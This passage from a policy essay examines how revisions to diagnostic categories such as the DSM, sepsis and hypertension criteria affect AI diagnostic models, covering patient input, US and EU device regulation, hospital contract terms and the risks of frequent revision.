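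Aftab's most useful objection for anyone building a model concerns diagnostic thresholds. Robert Spitzer said depression required five symptoms because four seemed too few and six too many. According to Aftab, the 12 months required for prolonged grief disorder was reportedly set longer than research supported to avoid a public backlash. He accepts best guesses as a starting point but wants the DSM to include the evidence for each threshold and whether a different one would suit another purpose. If the next DSM did this, a reviewer could see which thresholds rest on a value judgement.

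### What patients and the public can influence

The public can comment on a proposed change to the DSM, but the American Psychiatric Association doesn't have to show what it did with the comments. Gagné‐Julien and Friesen (2026) report in *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision Process?* that the DSM-5 drafts drew about 13,000 comments. Outsiders can't read them or learn how many came from patients and, with a few exceptions, can't learn whether the working groups considered them seriously. Under the current procedure, one patient representative sits on the steering committee and none sits on the committees that review the evidence.

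Patients know things about distress and the effects of a label that a psychiatrist may not, although they can't settle from experience alone whether two disorders share a cause. Spitzer called patient participation in the DSM-5 "politically correct nonsense". The manual's makers gave a more careful reason for keeping patients out of the working groups. They argued that subjective data from patients would conflict with an objective, scientific process. But psychiatric criteria consist largely of what patients report, and many thresholds depend on how much distress or impairment is too much.

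Giving a patient a seat on the committee doesn't guarantee independence, either. The patient representative on the DSM-5 task force had led an advocacy organisation that critics accused of conflicts of interest. He had reportedly received payments for talks promoting an antipsychotic for an unapproved use. Gagné-Julien and Friesen also warn of tokenism, in which an organisation invites patients for appearances and ignores their advice.

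The committee for the next DSM plans focus groups with patients and caregivers. One of its members told NPR that earlier editions had included too few voices, according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*. Veldmeijer and colleagues call this planned role for patients and caregivers "largely consultative", and *Revising the DSM-VI*, an opinion piece by people with lived experience from eight countries, warns that the revision could strengthen a narrowly biomedical view of distress. One easy improvement would be to publish every comment with a short reply, so that people whose advice was rejected could at least see why.

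### Changing an approved model in the United States

Most AI medical devices reach the American market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The maker must apply again before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the maker can later make the changes listed in the plan without a new application.

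Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. For example, software might detect sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, using the original SOFA score. Its plan might allow yearly retraining on new records if each new version still detects at least 80% of cases at a specificity of 85%. If a version detects only 79%, the maker can't release it under the plan.

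The law doesn't mention revised disease definitions, so its general limits determine whether the plan could also let the maker change what counts as sepsis. The FDA expects changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use, and its rules describe a device's indications in terms of both the disease and the patients. A maker could argue that the software detected sepsis before the revision and still does, and that the medical profession, not the maker, changed the definition. A regulator could reply that the evidence for the device came from patients classified under the old definition, and that nobody has tested the device on the patients the new one adds.

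The regulator's argument is stronger when a revision adds many people or changes what follows from the diagnosis. The lower American threshold for hypertension mostly added people who needed advice rather than drugs, so a false alarm among them has different consequences. The maker's argument is stronger for a small, technical change such as the update from SOFA to SOFA-2, which reclassified few patients in the comparison described earlier. A plan might reasonably include that switch if it named the new score and set a pass mark for the patients whom the two versions classify differently.

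A maker could not credibly promise in a plan to follow whatever definition a committee later adopts. Nobody can label test patients under criteria that don't exist yet, so the maker could neither describe the change nor set a meaningful pass mark.

These rules apply when a maker changes a device. They set no deadline for replacing an outdated definition, although the FDA can act against a device that becomes unsafe. After a category is revised, the maker has little financial reason to update its device until customers complain, because updating costs money and the change might be refused.

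### Changing an approved model in the European Union

In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires the maker to document the conditions the software diagnoses and the patients it is for. Depending on the device's risk class, the maker must notify the body of substantial changes or get its approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. A new disease definition could easily affect safety or performance because it changes which answers count as correct.

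The regulation puts slightly more pressure on a maker who does nothing. Certificates last at most five years, and makers have to keep their clinical evaluation up to date, so an assessor can ask why a device still follows a definition that doctors have abandoned. But a transitional rule gives makers a reason not to update. Most diagnostic software that was on sale under the older directives can stay on the market until 31 December 2028, as long as the maker doesn't significantly change its design or intended purpose. Adopting a new definition could end that permission early.

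The AI Act adds a second set of rules, which treat AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for such products to 2 August 2028. From then on, a maker will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change to the intended purpose. For systems that go on learning, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the American plan, but makers must still comply with the device regulation.

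Systems already on the market before August 2028 generally fall under the new duties only if their design later changes significantly. A maker might therefore rush out an update before then and avoid major changes for as long as possible afterward.

The table applies both sets of rules to four kinds of change. Its answers are inferences from the rules, so a maker should check with the regulator or notified body before relying on them.

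| Change | American plan | European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer records under the same definition | Yes, if the plan describes it | Probably, if documented in advance; the notified body may still need to review it |
| Switching to a second definition that the maker named and tested in advance | Possibly, if few patients change diagnosis | Possibly under the AI Act; device law may still require approval |
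| Following any future definition | No | No |
| Adding a large new group of patients | Probably a new application | Probably a new assessment |

Software that reports a measurement avoids much of this. A blood test for creatinine needed no redesign when laboratories replaced the kidney equation.

Patients have less say over the approval of a revised model than over the DSM. The public can comment on a new definition of autism, for example, but usually not on the software that will apply it. The FDA usually keeps an equivalence application confidential until it has decided, and a notified body works under a contract with the maker.

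### What a hospital can require by contract

A hospital can act without waiting for a regulator by refusing to buy or keep using a model unless the supplier accepts certain terms. Nobody appears to have tested whether such terms keep models current, but each addresses a specific gap in the rules.

The documentation should name the definition and its version, such as "Sepsis-3, SOFA-2, onset at the first suspicion of infection" rather than "detects sepsis", so that a reviewer knows what to test. The contract should give the cut-off and forbid the supplier to change it or the definition without notice, because a hospital can't investigate a change it doesn't know about.

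A second contract term can require a review of the model whenever a named authority revises the category. The supplier might have 30 days to say whether the revision affects the model and 90 days to report results on the discordant cases. The hospital would then decide whether to keep the model, restrict it or switch it off. The contract should state who pays for relabelling and retraining, since a supplier has little reason to offer to pay once the hospital depends on the product.

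The number of reviews depends on how many categories the model covers. About 0.3% of the American codes changed in the latest annual update. If changes were independent and equally likely for every code, a model with 20 codes would have a 6% chance of being affected in a year. For a model with 1,076 codes, the number in the ECG dataset described earlier, the chance would be 96%. These figures are probably too high because they treat each new code as a change to an old one. Even so, a supplier with a broad model needs a permanent routine for reviewing revisions, while one with a narrow model can handle them as they come.

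The contract should also set a fixed expiry date, perhaps two years after installation, when the model stops unless the hospital renews it. Without such a date, an outdated model stays in use until somebody objects. Renewal also gives the hospital a chance to catch changes that no committee announced, such as a new habit among local doctors. The renewal test should begin several months before the expiry date so that the hospital doesn't lose a useful model because someone forgot the paperwork.

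Finally, patients need a way to contest a label. American patients can already ask a hospital to amend their records, and the hospital normally has 60 days to respond. It may refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Neither right helps much against a disputed category, because a diagnosis can be accurate under criteria the patient rejects.

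The hospital should therefore separate three kinds of complaint. If a measurement is wrong, staff can correct it and rerun the model. If the model misapplied the criteria, a clinician who hasn't seen its answer should make the diagnosis again. If the patient objects to the category itself, the hospital can record the objection, keep the case out of training data until someone has reviewed it, and send a yearly count of such objections to the supplier and the authority that maintains the definition. Forty objections to one category are a good reason to review it, even though they don't prove it is wrong.

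A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Hospitals that buy together could insist on a standard version, which would also save the supplier from negotiating a different one with each customer.

### The case for stability

Frequent revision causes problems even when each change is an improvement. The Association concedes that fixed editions helped the manual's users communicate in standard terms. MDLinx's *The DSM is getting a makeover* (2026) quotes a therapist on an anonymous online forum who expects consecutive studies to use different criteria because one began enrolling before an update and the other after it. A trial that enrols patients for three years could span three or four versions. Researchers can use one version for the whole trial and store the underlying symptoms, but the trial's results may then describe a group that no longer matches the current diagnosis.

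Access to care can depend on a diagnostic label too. After researchers found the genetic cause of Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, the DSM-5 dropped it from the autism section. Oquendo and colleagues acknowledge that some American insurers then stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms. The revision had a reasonable scientific basis, but the patients still needed the same care. Before removing a diagnosis, a committee that plans yearly updates should therefore ask insurers how they will respond. Insurers may also adopt updates at different speeds, so two patients with the same symptoms could get different coverage decisions.

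A revision can also affect legal protection, sometimes in the patient's favour. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 excludes "gender identity disorders" that don't result from a physical impairment. In *Williams v. Kincaid* (2022), a federal appeals court held that this exclusion doesn't cover gender dysphoria, partly because the DSM-5 had replaced the older diagnosis with one that focuses on distress. People who rely on such a ruling have good reason to want the next committee to revise the diagnosis carefully.

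An easier revision process is also easier to influence. Activists helped bring about the 1973 vote on homosexuality, and public events still prompt proposals. *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* (Mirhom, October 2026) cites a widely discussed case as well as clinical evidence. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a committee that can act within months has less time to separate the evidence from the publicity. Companies also have an interest in broader definitions, and Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue that the Association's income from selling the manual influences when it publishes revisions.

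Small changes can add up without anyone deciding on the total. If each yearly update made 3% more people eligible for a diagnosis, the number eligible would be 34% higher after ten years, even if no single update looked important. A committee could guard against this by comparing every proposal with a fixed baseline, such as the 2022 criteria, as well as with last year's version.

None of this justifies keeping a boundary that harms people. Thyroid patients would not have benefited if pathologists had waited ten years to rename their tumours. The Association could publish corrections of wording as soon as they are ready, and changes to who has a disorder on a fixed date each year, with several months' notice. Makers could use that time to relabel and test, and insurers to adjust their rules.

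### Model makers as unofficial classifiers

A company can change a diagnostic boundary in practice without changing any manual. Suppose one supplier sells an obesity model to 300 hospitals and sets the 2025 commission's definition as the default. Doctors who have never read the commission's report would begin to record preclinical obesity. The supplier might announce the default in a release note, but it would have chosen one expert group's definition over another's without a public comment period.

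General chatbots are even harder to supervise. American and European medical device laws both depend heavily on what the maker says a product is for. If a company doesn't offer its chatbot for diagnosis, it may never need approval for an update that changes how the chatbot describes ADHD to millions of people, and it may not notice the change.

The next DSM could give companies a more formal role. Some candidate biomarkers combine brain recordings, eye tracking and cognitive tests, and the committee is also considering data from wearable devices. Software usually has to combine such measurements into a result. If the manual defined a subtype of psychosis by the result from one company's software, an update could change who has the subtype without a vote by the trustees. The same could happen with groups that an algorithm finds in patient records. The Association could prevent this by admitting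 only tests whose method is public and whose software stays unchanged until a committee approves a new version.

Companies still can't replace the official classifiers by themselves, because insurers pay according to ICD codes, courts refer to published diagnoses, and doctors can overrule software. None of the sources discussed here documents a case in which a model's diagnostic boundary displaced one set by a committee. But if an insurer, a guideline or a law began to accept a product's output as proof of a diagnosis, whoever controls the product's updates would also control the category. They should then have to publish proposed changes, disclose conflicts of interest and answer public comments, as a committee does.
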